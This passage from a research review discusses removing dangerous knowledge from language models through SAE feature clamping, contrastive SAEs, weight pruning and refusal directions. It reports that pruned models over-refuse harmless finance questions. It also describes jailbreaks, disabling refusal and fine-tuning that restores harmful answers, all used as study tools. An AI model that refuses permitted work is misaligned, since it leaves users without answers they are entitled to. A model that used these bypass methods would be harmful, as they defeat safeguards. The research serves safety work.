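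Most of the graph looked as the researchers expected. Features for the word "bomb" and for weapons fed into features for harmful requests and refusals, which in turn promoted the first word of the refusal. But the researchers found no feature that seemed specific to bomb-making. This was odd because their earlier work suggested that the model refuses only once it recognises that a request is about making bombs, not just about bombs. One bomb feature did promote the harmful-request features, but it was more active on a harmless question about detecting bombs, which the model answered. When they set that feature aside and traced the harmful-request features further back, they found mostly error nodes.

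The graph was still useful because its features exposed a behaviour that nobody had expected, although they did not explain it. The graph gave little weight to the word "make", which implied that the model would also refuse a disguised question about detecting a bomb. The model did refuse, and its reply wrongly implied that the user had asked how to create one.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to remove bomb-making knowledge by finding its features in a list and switching them off. But the graph traced a refusal, which a model can produce without using any knowledge of how bombs work. A graph of a harmful answer might have contained more specific features.

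### Labels based on too few examples

Some features in the graph looked specific to making bombs when the researchers viewed them with examples from a public dataset. They then wrote more varied prompts and found that one of these features was also active on a bomb emoji and on usernames and code containing "bomb". Its activity was 89% of the highest value in the public examples on a plain question about how to make a bomb, and 115% on a username containing "bombay".

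A second feature seemed to represent harmful requests about bombs. Its activation reached 78.8% of the highest public value on a direct question about making a bomb, 78.2% on a question about the contents of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a book known for its bomb recipes, and 67.6% on a question about chemical weapons.

The public dataset was too narrow to show what else activated these features. A developer who clamped the "bomb" feature because of its apparent meaning would interfere with questions about slang and Python code, with no evidence that the feature carried any knowledge of explosives. Writing varied prompts catches such mistakes, but it takes time, so it is practical for five features and much less so for the hundreds an automatic method may consider.

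### One feature for several concepts

Checking more examples can correct a bad label but can't repair a feature that mixes several concepts. Two of the features that *CRISP* selected for removing dangerous biology from Gemma 2 2B had unrelated public labels, one about flowers and the other about financial crises. The "flower" feature was also active on text about viral replication and genome transcription, and the "financial crisis" feature on text about poisoning and terrorism. The researchers leave open whether the SAE has mixed these concepts or the labels describe only part of what each feature represents.

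If only the label is wrong, the mistake does not affect CRISP, which does not use the labels. If the feature is mixed, training the model to suppress it could also damage the model's knowledge of flowers. Gemma's overall MMLU accuracy did not fall after the biology removal, so any such damage was either small or outside what MMLU tests.

### One concept spread over several features

A dictionary can also divide a concept too finely. As the dictionary grows, a broad "virus" feature may split into narrower ones for influenza, plant viruses and vaccines. A developer has to find all of them, because the model can still use any that remain. However, some features that are active on a large share of all tokens remained in a dictionary of 30 million features, although Anthropic had expected them to split. Its researchers could suggest a plausible meaning for six of the ten most frequently active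 features.

Absorption is a related problem that is harder to notice. It arises because SAE training penalises the total strength of the active features. Suppose a model represents "virus" as $(1, 0)$ and whatever distinguishes influenza from other viruses as $(0, 1)$. A text about influenza produces the activation $(3, 4)$, which a dictionary can rebuild in two ways:

$$(3,\ 4) = 3\,(1,\ 0) + 4\,(0,\ 1) = 5\,(0.6,\ 0.8)$$

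Both are exact, but the total strength is 7 with two features and only 5 with one. Training therefore favours a dictionary with a single influenza feature that has absorbed part of the virus direction. The general virus feature is then active on text about every virus except influenza. Its label still looks right, because every example that activates it is about viruses. If a developer suppresses this feature, the model's activations on influenza text do not change. Reading the feature's strongest examples cannot reveal this gap, because the feature is inactive on the influenza texts.

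### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

The features also depend on the training run. Anthropic cites an earlier comparison of SAEs from several runs, in which the features active on many tokens covered consistent subspaces but the individual directions often differed. In two dimensions, for example, one run might produce $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ while another produces $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Both pairs can describe every activation in the plane, but suppressing $(1, 0)$ has a different effect from suppressing $(0.8, 0.6)$.

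If the same is true of features for dangerous subjects, removing a whole subspace should be more reliable than clamping one direction inside it. That would favour methods like SSPU and LOCUS, which work with subspaces. But features active on a large share of tokens tend to represent things like punctuation and grammar, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether rare virology features are equally unstable.

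One way to avoid the problem is to use the model's own neurons, which do not depend on a separately trained dictionary. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that MLP neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, because they are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Neurons can still mix concepts, as in their example of a Colorado neuron with a rare second role related to tornadoes.

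### Larger dictionaries

If features mix concepts because the dictionary is too small, a larger one should help. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi tested this on four small models in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (November 2026). They fine-tuned each model on TOFU's fictitious authors, then trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 features at every layer. For each author to be forgotten, they found the features with the highest average strength relative to the retained authors. They weakened 50 to 500 of these while the model ran, suppressing the most distinctive ones most strongly.

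They scored each edit by its selectivity, which compares the added loss on the two kinds of text:

$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{forget}} + \epsilon}{\Delta_{\text{retain}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If an edit adds 0.60 to the loss on the forgotten author and 0.10 to the loss on the others, its selectivity is about 6. A score of 1 means the edit harms both equally. The table gives the average over all layers.

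| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries greatly helped the two largest models, but GPT-2 Small got slightly worse. Hatua and colleagues think that a larger dictionary helps only if the model itself keeps the concepts reasonably separate. To test this, they measured what share of the features active on either kind of text were active on both. Among the features that best distinguished the forgotten author, this overlap fell from 90% to 47% in GPT-2 Large as the dictionary grew, but rose from 89% to almost 100% in GPT-2 Small. The pattern was less regular in Llama, where the overlap rose from 91% to 95% between 4K and 16K features even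 though selectivity improved.

Two aspects of the experiment may exaggerate the benefit of a larger dictionary. The edit replaces the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so any reconstruction error adds loss on both kinds of text and pulls the selectivity towards 1. A larger dictionary usually has a smaller error, which would raise its score even if its features were no more specific. This could explain why GPT-2 Large scored close to 1 with the two smallest dictionaries. Also, 500 features make up about 12% of a 4K dictionary but less than 1% of a 64K one, so suppressing that many is a much lighter edit in the larger dictionary.

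In the experiment, selectivity varied a lot between layers, but no part of the network was consistently best across the four models. A developer would therefore have to search for a good layer to edit in each new model.

The best place to intervene may even differ between facts in the same model. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the internal pathways behind individual facts about TOFU authors. Facts that were easy to remove used shorter pathways in the early and middle layers, while facts that were hard to remove used longer pathways closer to the output. They then used these pathways to assemble easier and harder forget sets. Averaged over several fine-tuning methods, the score for successful forgetting was 61.1 on the easy set, 57.8 on the standard set and 43.7 on the hard set. With NPO, the score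 fell from 54.0 on the standard set to 35.7 on the hard set. If dangerous knowledge varies in the same way, an edit at a single layer could remove the easy facts and leave many of the others.

### A small target in a large background

A larger dictionary does not change what SAE training rewards. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that the usual training objective neglects narrow targets. Suppose that an activation is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, and that these contributions and the errors in rebuilding them are uncorrelated. The reconstruction loss is then

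$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j)$$

where $E_j$ is the energy of concept $j$, meaning the average squared length of its contribution, and $C_j$ is the fraction of that energy the SAE captures. If the background has an energy of 1,000 and the target has 3, capturing another 1% of the background lowers the loss by 10. Capturing the whole target lowers it by only 3. An SAE with limited capacity therefore has more to gain from the background, even if the target matters a great deal to the model's answers.

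To measure the imbalance, Zehavi and colleagues took activations from the fourth-last layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They found the three directions along which the background text (retained authors and Wikipedia) varied most, with a total variance of 3,787,695. They then removed these directions from the activations on the forgotten authors. The three strongest directions in what was left had a total variance of 11,517, so the background figure is about 329 times larger. The smaller figure excludes any part of the target that lay along the background directions, and describes the part that a selective edit would have to isolate.

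Their remedy, SCALPEL, trains an SAE to distinguish the target from the background as well as to rebuild activations. They first rewrite the text about each forgotten author in many forms, such as biographies, paraphrases and translations into another language and back, while keeping the names, dates and other facts the same. Each version should therefore share the facts but differ in style. They then add a contrastive loss for each token $i$:

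$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{A_i^+}{A_i^+ + A_i^-}, \qquad A_i^{\pm} = \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(i,j)/\tau}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ measures how similar the feature strengths of two tokens are, from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. $A_i^+$ adds up the similarities to other tokens about the same author, and $A_i^-$ adds up the similarities to background tokens. With $\tau = 0.5$ and one token of each kind, the loss is 0.69 when both similarities are 0.6. It drops to 0.22 if the similarity to the same-author token rises to 0.9 and the similarity to the background token falls to 0.2. Training therefore favours features that respond to the same author in every version of the text and stay inactive elsewhere.

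SCALPEL also divides the dictionary into a block for shared structure and a block for the targets, and it removes features only from the target block. It selects those that are much more active on an author than on the background. While the model runs, it subtracts their contribution multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ ablates the features. The researchers also tried values up to 32, which push the activation well below zero, as a negative clamp does.

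The new training made the features far more specific. With a standard SAE, the five most selective features for each author were on average 1.9 times as active on that author as on the background. The ratio rose to 4.0 with a single-block contrastive SAE and 24.5 with the two-block version. The next table shows each method's best score during tuning. The score is the average probability of the correct answer on retained and held-out questions, minus the probability on questions about the forgotten authors.

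| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Contrastive SAE, one block | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL, two blocks | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| Gradient difference | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

SCALPEL roughly matches RMU and gradient difference without changing the model's weights. Zehavi and colleagues also describe it as competitive with both in their final tests, which repeated the whole process five times for each model. Its advantage over the standard SAE is much larger, at least on Qwen and Llama. However, that SAE had at most 8,192 features. Hatua and colleagues tested a version of the same Llama model on the same benchmark and got much better selectivity with 64K features than with 8K, so a larger standard SAE might have done better too.

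The table also shows that more selective features do not necessarily produce better removal. On Qwen, the two-block version's features were about six times as selective as the one-block version's, but its tuning score was no higher. Zehavi and colleagues tested 50 feature-author pairs one at a time and found that higher selectivity generally meant better removal, with many exceptions. They suspect that a feature's direction, which their selectivity score does not measure, also matters.

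All of these tests concern fictitious authors, not weapons, and the team has not completed a test on WMDP biology. Their theory implies that contrastive training helps less when the target already has a lot of energy, as a broad subject like virology may. But the dangerous part of virology may be as small a share of the subject as one author is of TOFU. SCALPEL might suit that problem well if somebody can collect enough varied text on the dangerous part alone.

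### Finding a feature and proving that removal depends on it

Even a highly selective feature may only indicate that a subject is present. Ablating Farrell and colleagues' evolution feature, for example, changed nothing. To show that an answer depends on a feature, a researcher has to intervene on that feature and compare the result with the same intervention on other features. Even then, if ablating a feature has no effect, other components may have compensated for its loss.

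A drop in WMDP accuracy does not show that a developer edited the part of the model that stores the dangerous knowledge. A model's answer passes through many layers, so scrambling the activations at one of them, as RMU does, can block the answer no matter where the model stores the knowledge.

Researchers have the same difficulty when they try to identify weights instead of features. *LACUNA* (2026) cites earlier evidence that targeting the weights that localisation methods select has no causal effect on whether unlearning succeeds. It also explains why the usual checks on these methods are circular. If one attribution method decides which weights hold a fact, and researchers judge another method against those weights, they learn only whether the two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

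LACUNA confines new information to weights chosen before the model learns it, so the researchers know which weights a localisation method should find. This makes the test much fairer, but a method that finds planted facts could still fail on virology that a model learned from thousands of documents, because nothing confined that knowledge to a chosen set of weights.

LOCUS's ranking of modules generally did much better than a random choice, so the evidence against localisation is not conclusive. But LOCUS finds places where an intervention disrupts correct answers, and the model may store the knowledge elsewhere.

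### Choosing features by their effect

Advocates of SAEs can reply that the features are useful but researchers have chosen them badly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely in the answer. Researchers usually choose features by the text that activates them. This favours input features, which may have little effect on what the model writes.

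To find output features, Arad and colleagues first pass each feature's direction through the part of the model that turns activations into predictions, which gives the 20 tokens the feature should promote most. They then strengthen the feature while the model reads a neutral phrase and measure how far the most favoured of those tokens rises in probability and rank. The method needs only one run of the model per feature and no text about the subject.

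Two features in Gemma 2 2B show the difference between input and output scores. A feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Strengthening it moderately had no useful effect, and strengthening it further made the model repeat the word "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero for words about hair but a high output score. Strengthening it by the right amount led the model to write a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

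Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In a random sample of 100 features from each layer, input features were common in the first half of the network and output features in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. Farrell and colleagues clamped features in layer 3 of the same 26-layer model, and this result suggests that such features mostly detect what the text is about. That fits the suspicion that a clamp works largely by classifying the text and then disrupting the model.

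Arad and colleagues then tested their selection on AxBench, a benchmark for steering, which means pushing a model's writing towards a chosen concept. The score depends on whether the text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instructions. In the benchmark's original results on Gemma 2 9B, SAE features scored 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. After Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores, the averages were 0.546 and 0.470. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which brings SAEs close to methods that train on examples of each concept.

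The effect of the selection alone is smaller. When Arad and colleagues repeated the original test without discarding any features, they got 0.293 and 0.387, so choosing better features raised the scores by 86% and 21%. Asking the model to write about the concept scored about 1.07 at both layers. The averages also leave out concepts whose features failed the filter. A researcher demonstrating steering can drop those concepts, but a developer who needs to remove dangerous virology knowledge still has to remove it even if virology lacks a good output feature.

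Steering also differs from removal because a developer can steer a model towards a concept with one direction that promotes it, but to remove knowledge must deal with every route by which the model could reach the answer. An early feature with a low output score could still supply information that later layers need, so the score may be a poor guide to which features matter for removal. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov also worked on CRISP, which chooses features by their activity on text.

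Even for steering, selecting more of the top-ranked features doesn't always improve results. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several ranking methods on three tasks and found none that improved consistently as the number of selected features grew. Past a certain point, features with little or even the opposite effect outweighed the useful ones. A developer worried about missing part of the dangerous knowledge therefore can't rely on selecting more features to make up for a poor ranking.

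### A change of priorities at the laboratories

Some leading interpretability teams have become less hopeful of explaining models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's team described moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards solving specific safety problems. Arthur Conmy, who worked on the first clamping experiment, co-wrote the post.

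Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now wants to detect reasoning that models do not write down and find out why they misbehave. Lindsey reports progress with tools that translate internal activity into text. Some already support monitoring in production, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

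Finding features for monitoring is easier than finding features for removal. A monitor can use any feature that reliably becomes active when a dangerous subject comes up, even if the model doesn't need it to answer, and people can review false alarms. Removing knowledge requires finding the features that the answer depends on, including any that have split into several or been absorbed by others, without damaging harmless knowledge that depends on the same features.

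## Whether removal takes away knowledge or only the ability to voice it

A developer may be able to prevent harmful answers without finding the dangerous knowledge behind them. A model has to turn what it knows into an answer before anyone can use it. If a small part of the model does this for harmful answers and little else, the developer could remove that part and leave the knowledge in place. The model could still teach virology or help a moderator judge a post, but it could no longer write instructions for causing harm.

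In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for such a part among a model's individual weights rather than its features. They pruned the weights they found, setting them permanently to zero. Their method doesn't require an SAE or anyone to interpret labels.

### Choosing which weights to prune

The method starts from 412 harmful requests with answers, which the researchers collected from a copy of each model whose refusals they had disabled. The loss on each pair $x$ measures how unlikely the model finds the harmful answer:

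$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request})$$

Each weight $W_{ij}$ then gets a score, averaged over all the pairs:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right]$$

Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly the negative of its score. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is $-0.04$, its score is $-0.02$, and pruning it should raise the loss on harmful answers by about 0.02, which means the weight helps to produce them. If the gradient were $+0.04$, the score would be $0.02$, and pruning the weight would make harmful answers more likely. The method therefore prunes only weights with negative scores. The estimate is accurate only for small changes and is made for each weight separately, so the researchers still had to prune the weights together and test the result.

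Many of these weights also matter for harmless tasks. To protect those, the researchers scored every weight again on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign. They pruned only the difference between the two lists:

$$S = S_{\text{harmful}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{harmless}}(p)$$

Here $S_{\text{harmful}}(q)$ is the top fraction $q$ of weights for harmful answers, and $S_{\text{harmless}}(p)$ is the top fraction $p$ for harmless ones. The researchers chose $p$ and $q$ by trying many values and measuring harmfulness and accuracy on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz.

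The final list held only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters. For that model, $q$ was 0.004%, or about 320,000 weights, so the protection step seems to have discarded at least three-quarters of the candidates. That would mean most of the weights that matter most for harmful answers also matter for harmless ones, and only the rest were pruned.

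### Testing with refusal out of the way

The main experiments used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. The test requests came from a different collection and covered adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. An automatic classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and relevant its answer was.

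A model that refuses to answer scores close to 0 whether or not it could have answered. Orgad and colleagues therefore had to get past refusal to measure what the model could answer. They tried eight kinds of jailbreak, including one that disabled refusal inside the model.

Pruning reduced harmfulness in every kind of test, but by very different amounts. All three models' harmfulness scores fell by more than 99% under a jailbreak that used translated requests. Another test fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions, which tends to weaken refusal. In that test, pruning lowered Llama's score by 88% (from 0.300 to 0.036) but the larger Qwen's by only 32% (from 0.224 to 0.153). Against a jailbreak based on very long prompts, the pruned Llama scored slightly worse than the original at one prompt length.

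The hardest test disabled refusal and added a second jailbreak. In the runs used to study individual layers, the pruned Llama scored 0.35 on this test and the original scored 0.67. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. On held-back requests from the collection that supplied the pruning examples, pruning could lower Llama's score by 82% while lowering TriviaQA accuracy by no more than five points. The larger drop on these requests suggests that some of the effect is specific to the kind of request used to choose which weights to prune, though the settings may have differed.

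When the pruned models could not refuse, they often produced repetitive or incoherent text that looked like the gibberish from clamped and RMU-trained models. The researchers therefore checked whether any damage of this size would have the same effect. Pruning randomly chosen weights, matched to the original list in number, location and size, changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Pruning the next-ranked group of weights reduced harmfulness less than the original pruning did, and in Llama it did more damage to instruction following.

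### One component for several kinds of harm

Pruning weights chosen from malware requests alone also greatly reduced harmful answers about hate speech, physical harm and adult content. Pruning based on other categories transferred similarly. The researchers had removed requests that belonged to both the pruning category and the test category, so overlapping examples cannot explain this. The weights chosen for different harms also overlapped substantially, but they had almost no overlap with those chosen for trivia questions.

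This is good evidence that the pruned weights do not mainly store facts, because writing hate speech requires none of the technical knowledge needed to write malware. The weights more likely contribute to something harmful answers have in common, such as continuing to comply with a request the model represents as harmful.

But the harmful-answer weights do not seem to be a source of bad behaviour in general. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Pruning the harmful-answer weights before this fine-tuning reduced the effect only occasionally. Orgad and colleagues had to find a separate list of weights to reduce it reliably.

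None of the five test categories was specifically about biological or chemical weapons, and the researchers did not use WMDP. The transfer between categories makes it plausible that the method would also block answers about these weapons, but the researchers did not show that it does.

### Separation appears during alignment training

The harmful-answer weights are much easier to separate in models with safety training. To compare models fairly, Orgad and colleagues pruned each one at many strengths and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness for a given loss of TriviaQA accuracy. The table shows the results for a loss of up to ten percentage points. The first column of results is for a single jailbreak, and the second is for the jailbreak with refusal also disabled, which they tested only on models trained to follow instructions.

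| Model or training stage | Reduction, one jailbreak | Reduction, refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 57.2% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 18.3% | – |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, pretrained | 47.1% | – |
| OLMo 3 7B, after mid-training | 54.7% | – |
| OLMo 3 7B, after training on long texts | 77.6% | – |
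| OLMo 3 7B, after example conversations | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

OLMo's developers published the model at each stage of training, so the effects of pruning can be compared across stages. After OLMo had trained on example conversations, pruning appeared effective mostly because it made the model refuse more often. The reduction from pruning dropped to 38.5% once the researchers disabled refusal. After preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, the reduction stayed above 94% even without refusal. Mistral, which had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, resembled the earlier OLMo stage.

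Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training concentrates the parts needed for harmful answers into a small set of weights that pruning can isolate. They call this mechanistic compression. They also acknowledge that the later OLMo models had more training, and that only a controlled experiment could show whether alignment or the extra training caused the compression. The pretrained Qwen models look like exceptions, since pruning reduced the harmfulness of the 14-billion-parameter one by 97.2%, but that model already refused or added warnings in 48% of its answers, which suggests that its training data included examples of refusal.

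The method also worked better in larger models. The researchers could not separate harmful answers from general ability in the smallest Qwen chat model they tested, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They could in the 7-billion-parameter model, but with significant drawbacks, and the two larger models gave the best results. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but the method offers much less to anyone releasing a model straight after pretraining.

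### What the pruned models could still do

Orgad and colleagues then tested whether pruning to remove harmful answers also removed the ability to recognise and explain harm. They asked the models whether requests were harmful and why. The pruned models tended to refuse even these questions, so the researchers bypassed refusal to measure how well the models recognised and explained harm.

| Measure | Llama 8B, original | Llama 8B, pruned | Qwen 14B, original | Qwen 14B, pruned |
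|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests recognised as harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Explanations refused, without a bypass | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

The ability to produce harmful answers fell much further than the ability to recognise or explain harm, so the two are separable. The researchers describe the other abilities as "largely preserved", which is a little generous. The pruned Llama called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. In ordinary use, either pruned model would almost always refuse to tell a moderator why a post was dangerous.

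The reverse experiment supports the separation. When the researchers pruned weights that support refusal, the models refused far less and still produced harmful answers fluently, but their explanations of harm got worse. After one version of this pruning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen objected to a request about pirating software, saying that "pirate software" was ambiguous and might refer to games about pirates.

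A model's ability to explain why a request is harmful is weak evidence that it has the knowledge to fulfil it. A person can explain why poisoning someone is wrong without knowing any toxicology. The claim that dangerous knowledge survives pruning therefore depends on other evidence, such as the small loss of accuracy on general knowledge tests and the return of harmful answers after fine-tuning.

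### Factual knowledge did not separate

The researchers also tested whether their method could isolate any ability they chose by repeating it with 1,000 TriviaQA questions in place of the harmful requests, looking for weights that support factual recall. In all three models, pruning those weights lowered factual accuracy and the ability to give harmful answers roughly in proportion, and they found no setting that removed one and spared the other.

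This is discouraging for attempts to remove knowledge itself, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A detailed harmful answer contains facts, so a model that can no longer recall facts should give worse harmful answers too. TriviaQA also covers many subjects, while a developer would want to remove knowledge of only one narrow field. A closer test would prune knowledge of one science and measure the effect on knowledge of another. Fine-tuning methods like RMU and CRISP have lowered accuracy on hazardous biology with much smaller losses on MMLU, although some of the knowledge may be hidden rather than removed.

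### The cost to ordinary users

The pruned models did about as well as the originals on most tests of reasoning, mathematics, code and general knowledge. Instruction following declined most, largely because the models had become too cautious.

The researchers looked for this problem in financial advice, where many questions are harmless but models learn to refuse some, such as those about insider trading. On harmless questions, Llama's refusals rose from 2.3% to 70.1%, and its share of full answers fell from 86.4% to 12.1%. The two Qwen models usually still answered, but they apologised first in 73.0% and 45.9% of cases, which neither had done before. A model that refuses most questions about personal finance would be hard to sell, and standard benchmarks would barely show the problem.

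Virology and computer security also have harmless questions that closely resemble requests models learn to refuse, so these fields might suffer in the same way. Orgad and colleagues present their work as a source of insight rather than a defence ready for use.

### Harmful answers partly return

To test whether the knowledge was still there, the researchers fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful requests and answers. The models regained much of their ability to give harmful answers. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model the details of five kinds of harm, so most of what the models then wrote must already have been in their weights.

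The recovery was incomplete, and the automatic classifier tended to overestimate it. A second model rated how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions. After the same fine-tuning, the unpruned models had a median rating of 9 out of 10. The pruned models were rated lower because some of their answers had the right format but little content. For example, when asked to design a tool for writing fake business reviews, the unpruned Llama listed the tool's features in detail, and the classifier scored its answer 0.95. The pruned Llama gave only a name and a one-sentence description, but the classifier still scored its answer 0.81.

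Orgad and colleagues interpret the recovery as evidence that pruning disrupts the model's ability to produce harmful answers but leaves the knowledge in place. The missing detail could mean that 30 examples were too few to restore that ability fully, or that pruning did damage some of the knowledge. Longer fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations, especially if the training examples contained none of the details in the test answers.

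### From weights to features

The experiment did not use features, so it does not show that these weights amount to the long-sought feature for harmful answers. A weight affects how a model processes every text, while a feature may be active on one text and not on another. Tens of thousands of weights might together produce or read a single feature, or many.

The experiment also shows only that the weights are necessary for the model to give useful harmful answers, since it gives far fewer without them. They are not sufficient, because a model that keeps only these weights stops working. Writing any harmful answer also takes grammar, facts and reasoning, and the model handles these with the same parts it uses for harmless writing.

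To see whether the effect was concentrated in particular layers, the researchers looked for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which pruning worked about as well as pruning every layer. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough in models with 32 to 64 layers. For harmful answers, the shortest run in Llama was 16 of its 32 layers, and in the Qwen models no run covering half the network was enough.

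This makes it less likely that clamping features at one layer, as most of the clamping experiments did, would get the same result. It might still work, because weights in many layers can write to the same direction in the residual stream. Finding out would require comparing SAE features before and after pruning.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that each has a single direction in activation space that controls refusal. Removing this direction from a model's activations largely stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Removing it barely changed accuracy on MMLU, science questions or school mathematics.

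The refusal direction controls whether a model declines a request. Removing it means the model can give harmful answers that it would previously have withheld, without any new training, so the knowledge must already have been there. The pruned weights have a different role, because the pruned models' harmful answers were less useful even when refusal was disabled. Arditi and colleagues do not claim to know what concept the refusal direction represents.

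*Minionese* (2026) describes two later studies that complicate the idea of a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. This agrees with the pruning results, which also showed that recognition and refusal can be separated.

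*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, from requests for help with crime to questions too vague to answer. Pairs of directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Using SAEs, the researchers found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, and others specific to particular kinds.

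The result shows that eleven different directions can all control the same behavior, so changing that behavior by pushing along one of them does not show that the model normally uses that direction. Likewise, a feature that appears to switch off dangerous answers is not necessarily one the model normally uses.

Post-training seems to create much of this structure. In one example from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a refusal direction taken from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B did not change a refusal by the chat version, but a direction taken from the chat version did. This is consistent with the OLMo results, where harmful answers became much easier to separate after preference training.

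### Knowledge that appears in the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so knowledge can appear there too. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU can stop such a model from giving the right final answer while its reasoning still contains sensitive information, including hints about which option is correct. A multiple-choice test that scores only the final answer would count this as successful removal.

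A company can hide a model's reasoning from its users, but someone who downloads the model can read it. The same study found that existing removal methods often damage reasoning ability, so a developer may make the model less useful without removing the knowledge.

### Rebuilding a missing answer

As Barez and colleagues warned, a model may rebuild a deleted procedure from harmless knowledge, such as ordinary chemistry and physics. It might also give a different route to a harmful substance. Pruning seems particularly vulnerable because it leaves the facts in place. A user could ask a series of innocent-looking questions and assemble the answers. Orgad and colleagues tested translated and encoded requests, but those still asked for something harmful. The side effects of pruning fell on topics close to those that models learn to refuse, so pruning might have little effect on answers to questions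 that resemble ordinary homework.

Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem with family relationships. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yadav and colleagues define a fact $k$ as deeply unlearned only if nobody can deduce it from what the model retains:

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\ R)$$

Here $K$ is the set of facts the model knew, $U$ is the set it has lost, $R$ is a list of logical rules, and $\Omega$ gives everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules. Wu and colleagues used invented families with 400 relationships and 48 rules to test four unlearning methods on four models, aiming to remove one fact at a time. The methods either left the fact deducible or removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

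*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on larger and newer models with facts from Harry Potter. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that Arthur is the father of both. The paper's method searches for such chains of facts and removes the set of facts that breaks every chain with the smallest total loss, where a fact counts as a greater loss if the model is more confident about it.

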